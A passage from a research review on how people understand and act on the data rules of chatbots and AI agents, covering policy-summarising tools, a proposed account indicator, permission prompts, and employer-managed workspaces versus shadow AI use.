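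The flattering answers may be the hardest to spot, because a user has no reason to doubt a calm summary. The company that wrote the policy can influence the summary through its wording. Some participants noticed the tone and found it irritating, but someone who looked only at the smiley would have missed it.

The researchers then made the tool find relevant passages first and answer only from those. They asked the new version 339 of the questions. None of its 196 answers contained invented information, and 185 were correct and faithful to the policy. For the other 143 questions, it replied that it didn't have enough information. In 87 of those cases the policy was silent or vague, so the refusal was reasonable. In 43, the tool had missed the passage or the question required reading the whole policy, and in 13 it had only part of the text.

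Users must therefore choose between a tool that nearly always answers but is sometimes wrong and one that is usually right but often declines. For a question about salary data, the cautious tool seems better. A refusal can also show users that the company has left the point vague.

Even a perfect reading of one policy would not answer the employee's question. King and colleagues found that companies put important rules on secondary pages, which a tool that reads only the main policy would miss. The answer to "Does OpenAI train on my chats?" also depends on whether she is using Plus with training on or her company's workspace, which a tool can't determine from the policy's text. To explain its own rules to her, an assistant would need access to her account type and settings.

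### A line beside the text box

A provider already has that information and could display it where people type. For example, a single line beside the text box could state which account is in use, whether the provider trains on the chat, how long it keeps the chat, and who can read it. This illustrative design draws on the studies above and in earlier sections, but it appears to have no published test. Here is what the line might show the employee in two of her accounts.

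| Part of the line | Personal account | Work account |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Personal (Plus) | Work (managed by your company) |
| Training | On: OpenAI may train on this chat | Off |
| Retention | Until you delete it, then up to 30 days | 90 days, set by your company |
| Who can read it | Some OpenAI staff and contractors; not your employer | Your company's administrators |

The work version assumes an Enterprise workspace whose administrators can read chats and have chosen 90 days. Clicking any part would open the setting or a longer explanation, as some of Cao and colleagues' participants wanted. The table below lists the evidence for each choice.

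| Design choice | Evidence for it | What nobody has tested |
|---|---|---|
| Always visible, beside the text box | Cao and colleagues' participants suggested badges that stay on screen | Whether people still notice it after a month |
| Name of the account | Users can sign in to two accounts in one app; three of Cao and colleagues' participants were unsure about monitoring at work | Whether it prevents mistakes between accounts |
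| Training on or off | Most British users did not know they could opt out; students changed settings when a panel showed them | Whether people understand what "on" means |
| Retention after deletion | 76% of British users expected immediate deletion | Whether a number corrects this belief |
| Who can read the chat | Firefox's text worked better when it named employers and internet providers | Whether the same holds for chats |
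| Same wording and order for every provider | Kelley and colleagues' standard formats improved accuracy and speed | Whether it helps people who aren't looking for the information |

Naming the readers has the best support, because Wu and colleagues measured what people believed, and the more effective text stated who could still see them. The weakest part of the case is the assumption that people will look. Most users ignored the company names that Chrome once displayed, and Microsoft's green shield has the same problem. A line naming the readers might do better because it would differ between accounts and appear next to where people are already looking, but both advantages are guesses.

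A provider could combine the line with a panel that opens only when the text doesn't suit the account. If the employee pasted forty names into her personal account, the panel might show that this is a personal account with training on, and include options to mask the names or switch to the work account. It would also have to include a warning that her employer could read the chat there, which she might not want either. An agent that opens files and visits websites would also need permission prompts, since the line describes only what happens to the chat.

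To test the design, researchers could assign people who use both a work and a personal account to one of three screens: the current screen, the same screen with the line added, or the same screen with both the line and the panel. After two months, they could cover the screen at a random moment and ask which account was open, who could read the chat and what would happen if the person deleted it. They could also count how often people switched accounts or masked something. A gain in the first week that disappeared by the eighth would support Ben-Shahar's view that people stop noticing. The researchers should also check whether the line makes people careless, because the student who turned off training then stopped masking details.

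The line would also have to stay true. Once the court ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted chats, "up to 30 days" would have been false for Plus users, and OpenAI would have had to change it on every screen that day. Otherwise, the line would have misinformed users, especially those who paid the most attention to it.

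## Whether understanding changes what people hand to an agent

Better notices protect people's data only if people act on them. The employee could read a notice beside the text box, understand that OpenAI may train on her chat, and paste the salary sheet anyway. With an agent, she may not need to paste it, because the agent can open the file itself.

### Worried users share anyway

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. Respondents considered chatbot conversations more sensitive than emails but less sensitive than phone calls, and 82% rated them as sensitive or highly sensitive. Their average agreement that their chats would stay private was 40 on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). Yet 47% said they discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35% said they discussed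 their finances and 27% said they used it for mental health support.

The share of people who rated chats as sensitive and the share who discussed health add up to 129%, so at least 29% of the sample did both. That isn't necessarily inconsistent, since people also consider a call to their doctor sensitive and make it anyway because they expect the doctor to keep it private. Doubt about privacy is harder to reconcile with what people shared, but the published averages don't show whether the people who doubted it were the ones who discussed their health.

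Tran and colleagues also gave each person 30 short scenarios in which someone received their ChatGPT conversations, randomly varying seven details, including the recipient, the purpose and whether the user had consented. Consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details affected how appropriate people rated the sharing, but the recipient and purpose had no detectable effect. Even the effect of consent was small, with sharing chats without telling the user scoring about 4 points lower than asking first on a 100-point scale where the average was 38. Half the participants finished the whole survey within about 18 minutes, so some may have read too quickly to notice whether the recipient was a hospital or an insurer.

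Participants were much less willing to give a chatbot access to their other accounts. Their willingness to share access to their email averaged 17 out of 100 in return for more personalised answers, and 25 in return for a subscription worth $200 a month. Tran and colleagues conclude that $200 is not enough to buy this access. But 72% of the sample used the free plan, and people who mostly use a chatbot for simple tasks, such as finding recipes, may have no use for a $200 subscription.

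### Why people share what they worry about

Some people may think the exchange is worth it. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) summarises privacy calculus, the theory that people weigh the risks of sharing something against the benefits in each situation. Others may have given up on privacy. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which chatbot users resigned themselves to disclosure as a "fair game" for what they got back, a phrase that could describe a good bargain or a defeat.

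A third group may have no usable alternative. The employee can't privately ask her employer's assistant about her pay, and she may not be able to afford a lawyer. People may also misunderstand the rules, in which case they aren't knowingly making a bargain.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change what people know or what they can choose, and see who behaves differently.

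| Reason for sharing | If someone explains the data rules | If she can have an equally useful variant with stricter rules | If the stricter variant is less useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange seems worth it | Little change, if she had judged the risks well | She switches | She mostly stays |
| She has given up on privacy | Little change | She stays, because she doubts the promise | She stays |
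| She has no usable alternative | Little change | She switches | She often switches |
| She misunderstands the rules | She shares less or looks for another variant | She may see no reason to switch | She stays until she understands the difference |

The categories overlap, because someone with only bad alternatives is also weighing drawbacks against benefits. Still, researchers would learn much more from making the offers in the last two columns than from another survey of how worried people are, and none of the user studies in this section included those offers.

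### A trip booked from a personal account

Agents complicate the problem because much of what they disclose is information the user never typed. Suppose the employee asks an agent in her personal ChatGPT account to book a weekend in Lisbon for herself and her brother. She tells it that the dates are in one of his emails, and she has already connected her mailbox, calendar and cloud drive. A real agent might work differently, but the booking could involve these transfers:

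| Step | What moves | Who receives it | Whose rules apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| She types the request | Destination and her brother's name | OpenAI | OpenAI's consumer rules |
| The agent searches her mailbox | Her brother's email and any others that match | OpenAI | OpenAI's consumer rules |
| It checks her calendar | That week's appointments, including one at a clinic | OpenAI | OpenAI's consumer rules |
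| It opens her cloud drive | Scans of both passports | OpenAI | OpenAI's consumer rules |
| It compares flights | Route, dates and number of travellers | A travel site | The site's own |
| It books the flights | Names, birth dates, passport numbers and her card details | The travel site, the airline and a payment company | Each company's own |
| It books a hotel | Names and arrival time | A booking site and the hotel | Each company's own |
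| It emails the itinerary | Flight and hotel details | Her brother and his email provider | The email provider's |

She typed only the first item. The mailbox search might also turn up a message from her brother about his divorce, and he never agreed to share it with an AI company.

Outside services can lead an agent to share more data. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a faulty or dishonest travel tool that asks for a passport number for a domestic flight. An agent may also send too much because a tool describes its needs vaguely. People's drawings of Gemini and ChatGPT showed that users often overlook one of the companies involved in even a simple hotel booking.

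The employee uses permission settings to control whether the agent may open the passport scans. The choice of variant is separate, and determines what OpenAI may do with the scans afterwards, such as how long it keeps them.

### What people let an agent use

Wu and colleagues (not the team that studied private browsing) asked 203 Americans to imagine training a personal assistant of the future. Participants first chose which data the assistant would need for some tasks. They then answered 20 questions about what it could share, with the options "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" and "never". Five questions included data that the task didn't need, and the researchers warned participants throughout that this could happen.

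In Wu and colleagues' study, participants who wrongly thought a task needed a piece of data agreed to share it about 78% of the time. Those who correctly saw that it was unnecessary still agreed about 38% of the time. This is the best evidence in these studies that people share less when they understand more, but the researchers didn't teach participants anything, so understanding may not have caused the difference. A cautious person might both doubt that an agent needs her birth date and refuse to share it.

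Almost all participants (97%) shared something unnecessary at least once, and 91% withheld something necessary at least once. They withheld passport information 54% of the time. In the travel questions, the cloud drive held documents such as passport scans. Participants chose "always" for only 18% of requests involving the drive, but "yes, but ask me next time" for another 56%.

Participants who had named travel as a privacy concern were also more cautious about specific travel requests, choosing "always" for only 20% of them, compared with 36% for participants overall. Participants agreed to 85% of travel requests that involved an email tool, whereas Tran's participants largely rejected giving a chatbot access to their email. The two samples answered different questions, and sharing one item is a smaller step than giving access to a whole mailbox. But people may also find it easier to refuse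 access in general than when they have a flight to book.

People can't answer a question about every item, so Wu and colleagues built a system to predict their decisions. It was right 85% of the time. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reused their data, emphasises how much the answers varied. The same person might share her location with one app and refuse it to another, and few requests got the same answer from everyone. A system that learned from these decisions would also learn people's habit of sharing too much.

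Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 American adults about nine tasks each, drawn from a set of 45. People were more willing to hand over travel and communication tasks than physical and mental health tasks. Those who trusted the agent more or expected to save money wanted more automation. Privacy concern had no detectable effect after controlling for the other factors.

That result doesn't show that people ignore privacy. If worrying about their data makes people trust an agent less, an analysis that adjusts for trust will hide part of the worry's effect. The tasks were also hypothetical, so the study measured what people wanted to delegate rather than what they gave an agent.

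### Other people's information

The employee's brother has a stake in what her agent shares about him. Guo and colleagues studied such cases with 169 Americans and 60 scenarios. In many of the scenarios, one person passed on private information about another. Participants imagined being the sender, the recipient or the person the information was about. Some read that a human would send the message, and others read that the sender's AI agent would. Participants then accepted or rejected nine versions of the message, which varied in how much detail they gave and how clearly they identified the person.

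One scenario involved a friend who had survived partner violence. The least revealing message said only that an unnamed friend had a healthier routine. The most revealing message named her, said she jogged in the park each morning, and identified a support centre where she had attended a meeting.

Using an agent made people less tolerant of names and other identifying details, but no more or less accepting overall. When the message was about someone else, recipients accepted the fully identifying versions 13 to 15 percentage points less often if an agent sent it, and the more detailed but anonymous versions 14 to 16 points more often.

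An agent could apply this preference to the Lisbon trip by leaving out both names while comparing flights and supplying them only to book. But the study doesn't support a single rule for everyone, because two people in the same role and situation agreed on only 59% of the versions on average. The employee therefore can't safely guess what her brother would accept. The study's scenarios involved messages to friends and other contacts, and people might feel differently about an AI provider storing the information.

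### Sending worries people more than reading

Using a real agent can make people notice risks that a questionnaire misses. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science students five tasks to do with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that can read files, run commands and send email. The students used it to find a tuition deadline in a folder, email a professor, compare internships, plan a schedule and check an assignment before submission. They rated the agent after each task.

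| Task | Trust (1 to 5) | Wish for the agent to ask first (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Find a deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internships | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students named the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest part of the email task. Most thought the email itself was adequate or good, and one still wanted a final check despite having told the agent to send it. Pochampally and colleagues call it "delegation regret" when the agent does the job well but the user wishes it had asked first. This may explain why people are willing to delegate communication in Wheeler's survey yet distrust an agent that sends email. They may want the agent to write the message but prefer to send it themselves.

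The folder task raised more concern about privacy. The folder also contained receipts and financial aid records, and several students worried that the agent had read financial documents unrelated to the question. Still, the students as a group felt much less need for the agent to ask before searching files than before sending email. The documents were invented and the email account was a test account, so none of the students' own data was at risk. Many said they would hesitate to connect their real accounts.

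Experienced users can also treat reading as harmless. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 98% said they were more likely to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 77% said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This makes sense if they mainly fear a broken program or a deleted file, but an agent that only reads a salary sheet can still pass its contents to the company that runs the model.

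Sixty-two percent of the practitioners said they would never grant access to sensitive data, and 59% said the same about email or other personal information. The study recorded only what they said they would do and did not observe them at work.

### Whether more prompts help

The simplest response to delegation regret is to make the agent ask more often. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared this with two alternatives. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions over a day that included a trip to the airport. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

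One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" separately for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Method | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time spent on permissions |
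|---|---|---|---|
| User decides on every action | 60% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| Model reviews actions first | 54% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| User sets rules in advance | 40% | 11 | 129 seconds |

Setting rules gave people the least protection. The gap was statistically significant when compared with deciding every time, but not when compared with the model's review, after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. In this group, 148 unrequested actions went ahead, and participants had approved 133 of them when asked.

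Before the simulated day began, participants said what they wanted the agent to do in various cases. Those in the group with rules later saw prompts for 56 unrequested actions that the same person had said the agent should never take, and they approved 24 of them. The session lasted about 11 minutes, so they are very unlikely to have forgotten their answers. Perhaps the details made an action seem more reasonable, or the trip made its benefit more obvious.

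The people who saw fewer prompts also didn't answer them more carefully. The rules group approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything. Part of this gap may arise because people who chose "never" for a category got no prompts in it, which left those decisions to more permissive people. That can't explain why the rules group blocked less overall, because its 40% block rate in the table includes actions stopped by "never" rules. Yan also found a similar result among the participants who were originally randomly assigned, before recruiting more people for the rules group alone.

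Yan's experiment therefore supports more prompts, at least for one short session, but it offers little evidence about how people respond after dozens of prompts in a day. Among Salerno's survey respondents, 48% believed they read permission requests carefully, but 34% had become less careful over time and 21% approved by default. One interviewee called checking every request exhausting. Salerno and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that users approve 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. That figure alone doesn't prove people are tired, since they may have wanted most of the requested actions. Combined with the interviews, though, it suggests that constant prompting is a poor safeguard for someone who uses an agent all day.

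For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agent products from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June 2026. Most relied at least partly on frequent permission prompts, and the automatic alternatives gave users little idea of how a model made its decisions. They found no way for users to set permission rules for the remote browser that ChatGPT's agent mode controls.

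A better arrangement might combine narrow access from the start with prompts for a few important steps. The employee could connect one folder instead of her whole drive, and the agent could ask before it paid or sent anything. Limiting access first matters for privacy because a prompt before the booking would reach her after OpenAI had received her calendar and both passports. A panel like the one that got students to mask names in a chatbot would not help either if it checked only what she typed.

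### Nobody tested whose rules the agent runs under

None of these user studies tested whether people would give an agent different data if they understood the variant's rules. Tran and colleagues recorded which plan people used (free, Plus or Pro) but did not vary it in their scenarios. The studies by Yan and by Wu and colleagues used imaginary assistants, so participants had no account type to consider. Guo and colleagues compared a human sender with an AI agent, and Pochampally and colleagues set up OpenClaw for their students.

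Salerno's interviews came closest to addressing whether understanding changes what people hand to an agent. One practitioner considered where their code would go and whether a company might train on it. Another felt more comfortable when the company hosted the model itself. In the survey, 31% said they were more careful with permissions at work than on personal projects, but this could reflect the value of the employer's code more than any difference in data rules.

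Researchers who design permission systems have also paid more attention to other dangers than to the agent's provider. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems, of which 15 stated what they were meant to guard against. Most of those focused on mistakes by the agent or on untrustworthy outside tools. Only one treated the agent's provider or platform as a possible adversary. A typical system could stop a travel site from getting a passport number it doesn't need without stopping the provider from storing the passport scan for years.

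Researchers could adapt Yan's simulated day to fill this gap. They could offer each participant a personal account and a work account, and tell half the participants how long the provider keeps what the agent reads, whether the provider trains on that data and who can see it. They could then compare which account each group chose for the airport trip and whether they let the agent read their bank transactions. If the informed group chose accounts differently but granted the same access, the explanation would have changed where their data went but not how much they shared.

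## Whether employers can make the choice for their staff

An employee who can open only one AI account at work doesn't have to choose between variants. If that account is an enterprise workspace, the provider doesn't train on her chats by default, whether or not she knows about training. This is the main attraction of letting employers choose, but it works only if staff use the chosen account and the employer understands it better than they do.

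### What people who use ChatGPT at work know

For *Chat First, Worry Later*, published in August 2026, Christoph Nirschl and three colleagues asked 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT in their jobs to mark 11 statements about how it handles data as true, wrong or unsure. On average, participants judged 36% of the statements correctly, while guessing true or wrong every time would have scored about 50%. But the researchers counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, so the low average partly reflects people who admitted they were unsure.

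One false statement was that ChatGPT's privacy policy guarantees to anonymise personal information, which the policy mentioned only as a possibility. Nirschl and colleagues report that 90% of participants wrongly believed the statement, although the figure apparently includes those who were unsure. Someone who believed it might paste in the salary sheet expecting OpenAI to remove the forty names.

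The 103 participants who knew of an employer's policy on AI tools averaged 39% on an 11-question test, and the other 121 averaged 34%, a gap of about half a question. The researchers acknowledge that the policies may not have caused even this gap, because companies that already take privacy seriously may be more likely both to write a policy and to have well-informed staff.

The most common rule, which 47 people reported, was to anonymise anything they typed into ChatGPT. This rule can protect the forty colleagues even if the person following it knows nothing about OpenAI's policy. But someone who thinks OpenAI already anonymises everything may see no point in following it.

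Policies may also replace people's own judgement. Among participants without a policy, those who worried more about privacy used ChatGPT less often and for fewer tasks. The researchers found no such link among those with a policy. Supporters of employer choice would welcome this, since staff seem to have left the decision to the company. But the groups were small, so chance could explain much of the difference, and worried employees who stop limiting their use are better off only if the company's policy is good.

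The researchers collected these answers when ChatGPT Enterprise had been on sale for about five months and Team for less than one, and they did not record which plan people used. One statement was that ChatGPT trains on users' data by default but lets them opt out. This was true of the consumer plans but false for Enterprise. Few participants can have been Enterprise users, but the survey can't show whether people with a company workspace understand its rules, or whether they are harmed less if they misunderstand them.

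### How many people use their own tools at work

The largest survey of AI at work suggests that many employees use tools their employer did not supply. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025) found that 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools, 42% used tools from their employer and 18% paid for public tools themselves. People could give several answers, and since the first two figures add up to 112%, at least 12% used both free tools and their employer's.

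The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* describes a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, more than 32,000 of whom had jobs. The survey began in November 2024, and many employers have probably bought workspaces since then. The 70% also covers more than chatbots, because the survey counted voice assistants such as Siri, which 45% of these employees used for work.

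About 48% said they had uploaded company information, such as financial, sales or customer data, to public AI tools, though some did so only rarely. More than half (56%) had used AI tools at work without knowing whether they were allowed to, and 19% of employees didn't know whether their organisation had a policy on generative AI.

Improper use, which included uploading company data and breaking rules, was most common where employers had banned generative AI. In those organisations 67% of employees reported it, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. The University of Melbourne and KPMG researchers suggest that bans may not work. They may be right, but employees can't break a rule their employer hasn't made, and some employers may have introduced a ban because staff were already uploading documents. Only 6% of employees reported a ban, so this group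 may also be unusual in other ways.

More recent interviews suggest that staff have kept using unapproved AI even after approved tools arrived. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 leaders at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. Leaders at 26 of the organisations described staff using AI without approval, and one estimated the share at "close to 80 or 90% of people". The other organisation had blocked unapproved tools early on.

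These are managers' impressions, and a manager can't see what staff do on their own phones, so the organisation that reported no unapproved use may have some it doesn't know about. Still, nearly all of these companies had unapproved use, even though they are heavily regulated and have security teams. One of the leaders had used an unapproved tool to prepare a technical report.

None of the leaders knew of staff running unapproved agents, but they may have missed some. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) points out that agents now run on company laptops and often don't appear in the IT department's records.

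### Why staff go round the approved tool

The leaders Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed rarely blamed bad intentions. Staff wanted to draft reports, summarise regulations or prepare slides faster, and a free chatbot was already on their phones. In some organisations, people had been using ChatGPT for so long before the company had a policy that they carried on afterwards.

The approved tool could also be worse or slow to arrive. One organisation worked in five-year planning cycles, and another had databases from the 1980s that its staff found hard to search. Approved tools also cost the company money, unlike free accounts. One leader said of employees whose company doesn't supply tools, "they'll find a way to get the tools". Some executives encouraged experiments before anyone had written rules for them.

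These reasons all concern the quality of the work or the time it takes. The employee with the salary spreadsheet has another reason. She doesn't want her employer to see her question, so a better workspace would not bring her back. The interviews probably missed people like her, because the researchers spoke to managers, and someone hiding a question from her manager is unlikely to have told him about it.

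### What an employer can control

An employer can start by supplying a workspace, and many of the Australian organisations bought Microsoft Copilot to do this. Several blocked public tools only after staff had an alternative. When people said they preferred ChatGPT or Claude, one company told them they could switch on some of the same models inside Copilot. That is a sensible answer for someone who likes a particular model, because she can use it under the company's data rules.

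Technical controls can keep personal accounts off the company's network. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes how the company's network equipment adds a label to each request a browser or app sends to Claude. Anthropic checks the label and refuses any account that doesn't belong to an organisation on the company's list. An employee who opens her personal account by mistake can't paste anything into it, so she doesn't need to recognise which variant she is using.

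OpenAI has a similar control for ChatGPT Enterprise. To use it, a company must run SSL inspection, in which its equipment decrypts the traffic between an employee's device and the internet. The control protects company data from personal accounts, but the decryption also gives the company the technical means to read what staff type. OpenAI's *Corporate network controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* adds that the control works in the ChatGPT phone app only if the company manages the device and has set it up for this. The control does not cover an employee's own phone on a mobile network. One Australian leader pointed out that staff can always photograph their screens.

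Agents need a further control, because an employee could connect her work mailbox to a personal assistant without pasting anything. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey in which 23.6% of 601 British people who used chatbots at work had given them access to another program, such as a calendar or email. The only significant predictor was whether the employer allowed chatbots; technical skill and concern about privacy did not predict it. This gives some support to the idea that the employer's decision matters more here than the employee's knowledge.

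Anthropic's *Restrict verified-domain connectors to your enterprise* explains how a company can stop staff from connecting their work Gmail to a personal Claude account. The connection fails when the employee signs in, with a message that her employer manages access through its own account. Unlike a badge at the edge of the window, this message appears when she makes the mistake and tells her which account to use.

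Most of the Australian organisations relied more on monitoring staff than on blocking services. Their software flagged uploads to outside services, and one organisation recorded more than 1,300 alerts in a month. Several leaders feared that a ban would push people onto personal devices, where the company could neither see the problem nor talk to anyone about it. Other organisations showed staff a warning screen before they opened a public tool. All the organisations blocked DeepSeek on government advice.

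No published study seems to compare what staff upload to personal accounts before and after their employer supplies a workspace or blocks the alternatives. Companies with monitoring software already have part of the data. The rest is on private phones, so they would also have to survey staff anonymously.

### A personal Copilot subscription on work files

Microsoft lets staff use a Copilot subscription they pay for themselves at work, under their employer's rules. *Employees can bring Copilot from their personal Microsoft 365 plans to work* (Baroudi, 2025), a post on the company's blog, presents this as a safer alternative to the other AI tools that people bring to work. When an employee uses her own Copilot on a salary spreadsheet, her subscription only switches on the Copilot features, and her work account determines nearly everything else.

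| What is at stake | What decides it |
|---|---|
| Whether Copilot can read the spreadsheet | Her work account's permission to open it |
| Whether Microsoft trains on the file or her question | The employer's contract with Microsoft, under which it does not |
| How long the exchange lasts and who can check it | The employer's retention and audit rules |
| Whether Copilot can search the web | The employer's setting for her work account |
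| How much she can use Copilot | Her personal subscription |
| Whether Copilot can search the company's other files | It can't without a licence from the employer |

Attaching the rules to the file may be the best design so far for people who don't understand the variants, because an employee can't weaken the file's protection by using the wrong subscription.

The same design could mislead her about her privacy. She pays for this Copilot and may think of it as hers, but her employer can audit the question about her pay. An employee who expected "personal" plans to be hidden from her employer would be wrong in this one case. Microsoft tells users that administrators can monitor and disable this use, but on a support page that users would have to look for.

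The option is on by default for commercial customers, so an employer that does nothing has in effect agreed to it. Several readers objected to this under Baroudi's post, and one wanted companies to opt in instead. A Microsoft employee replied that administrators can turn the option off. This is much like the argument over training on consumer chats, except that here an administrator must find the setting. Administrators are better placed to find it than most consumers, but an administrator at a small firm may never have heard of it.

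Another reader said his organisation had switched the option off almost immediately. He thought it would favour staff who could afford a subscription and pressure the rest to spend their own money to keep up. His objection is not about data protection, so stronger privacy terms would not address it.

### Whether employers understand what they have chosen

The case for employer choice depends on the assumption that a company's lawyers and security staff know more than its other employees. They probably do, but some of the Australian leaders were unsure of their own knowledge. One said his organisation was not expert in AI and relied on outside advisers. Another didn't know how suppliers used the organisation's data for their own purposes. Others were content to trust large, well-known companies, much as some consumers choose ChatGPT because it is popular.

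Products also change after a company has approved them. Leaders complained that suppliers switched on AI features in software the company already used, or replaced the model without telling anyone. An employer that examined Copilot in January might have a different product by June. Employers can still notice and respond to changes more easily than individuals, since they can ask the supplier and turn features off, but someone has to keep checking.

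An approved tool can also create a privacy problem inside the company. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues give the example of an AI analysis that could reveal "what someone else is getting paid" without breaking any access rule. The assistant might combine several files that the employee is allowed to open but would never have read together. The forty colleagues could then lose their privacy even if the employee used the safest variant the company offers and the provider did nothing wrong.

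### What it costs the staff

The most obvious drawback is monitoring. In the global survey, 42% of employees whose organisations used AI said it had increased the monitoring of staff, and 13% said AI had reduced it. The question covered every use of AI at work, so the answers don't show how many managers read chats. Some monitoring has a good purpose, such as when the Australian companies used it to find customer data on its way to a public chatbot. But the same software can also record that an employee asked ChatGPT about unfair pay.

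An employee may also bring old conversations with her when she joins a workspace. OpenAI lets people who join ChatGPT Business keep their personal workspace separate or merge it into the business one. If they merge, their data moves across and OpenAI deletes the personal workspace. Someone who wants a single account could easily choose to merge and forget a question she asked months earlier about her salary or her health. To make that one decision, she needs to understand the difference between the two variants very well.

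Anthropic's consumer terms, as copied in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Claude · Claude.ai Terms of Service*, also allow Anthropic to link a personal account that uses a work email address to the employer's account. The employer's administrator may then be able to monitor the personal account and see its contents. Anthropic says it will notify the user first, but it may skip this notice if the employer has already told her that it can monitor the account.

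An employer can therefore spare staff from learning about training defaults and retention periods, but staff still need to know that work material belongs in the work account and that the employer may be able to read whatever they put there. Companies have good reason to teach the first point but less reason to stress the second, because an employee who thinks about it may take some of her questions elsewhere.

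### People without an employer to choose for them

Small firms can buy a workspace, but not always the controls that keep staff in it. Anthropic offers its network restriction only to Enterprise plans and organisations that use its developer console, and its restriction on work mailboxes only to Enterprise plans. A bakery with six employees is unlikely to have an Enterprise plan, the developer console or the equipment needed for the network restriction. Its owner can pay for ChatGPT Business and ask everyone to use it, but the staff must then recognise the right account by themselves. The Australian study provides little evidence about firms this small, since only three of its 27 organisations had 100 employees or fewer.

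Self-employed people have to choose the variant as well as use it. A freelance bookkeeper who handles payroll for five clients has no security team to choose for her, and her clients probably don't know which variant she uses. If she wrongly believes that ChatGPT Plus comes with business terms, the people on those payrolls bear part of the risk.

Patients depend on the hospital to choose an AI tool that protects their data and on its staff to use it. *Chat First, Worry Later* reports that in 2023 staff at several Australian hospitals put patients' data into ChatGPT to write clinical reports without the patients' consent, and that the hospitals then banned it. A hospital workspace with strict terms protects a patient only if her doctor uses it, and she can't see which account the doctor has open. The workspace also doesn't cover questions she asks her own chatbot at home.

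Many people also use chatbots only outside work, including 305 of the 906 regular users whom Grosse and Ebert surveyed in the United Kingdom. People were also less careful in their free time, when 26% never removed sensitive details from what they typed, compared with 19% at work, perhaps because they felt freer with their own information than with their employer's. So people take less care with the accounts that no employer has chosen, where the provider is more likely to train on what they type.
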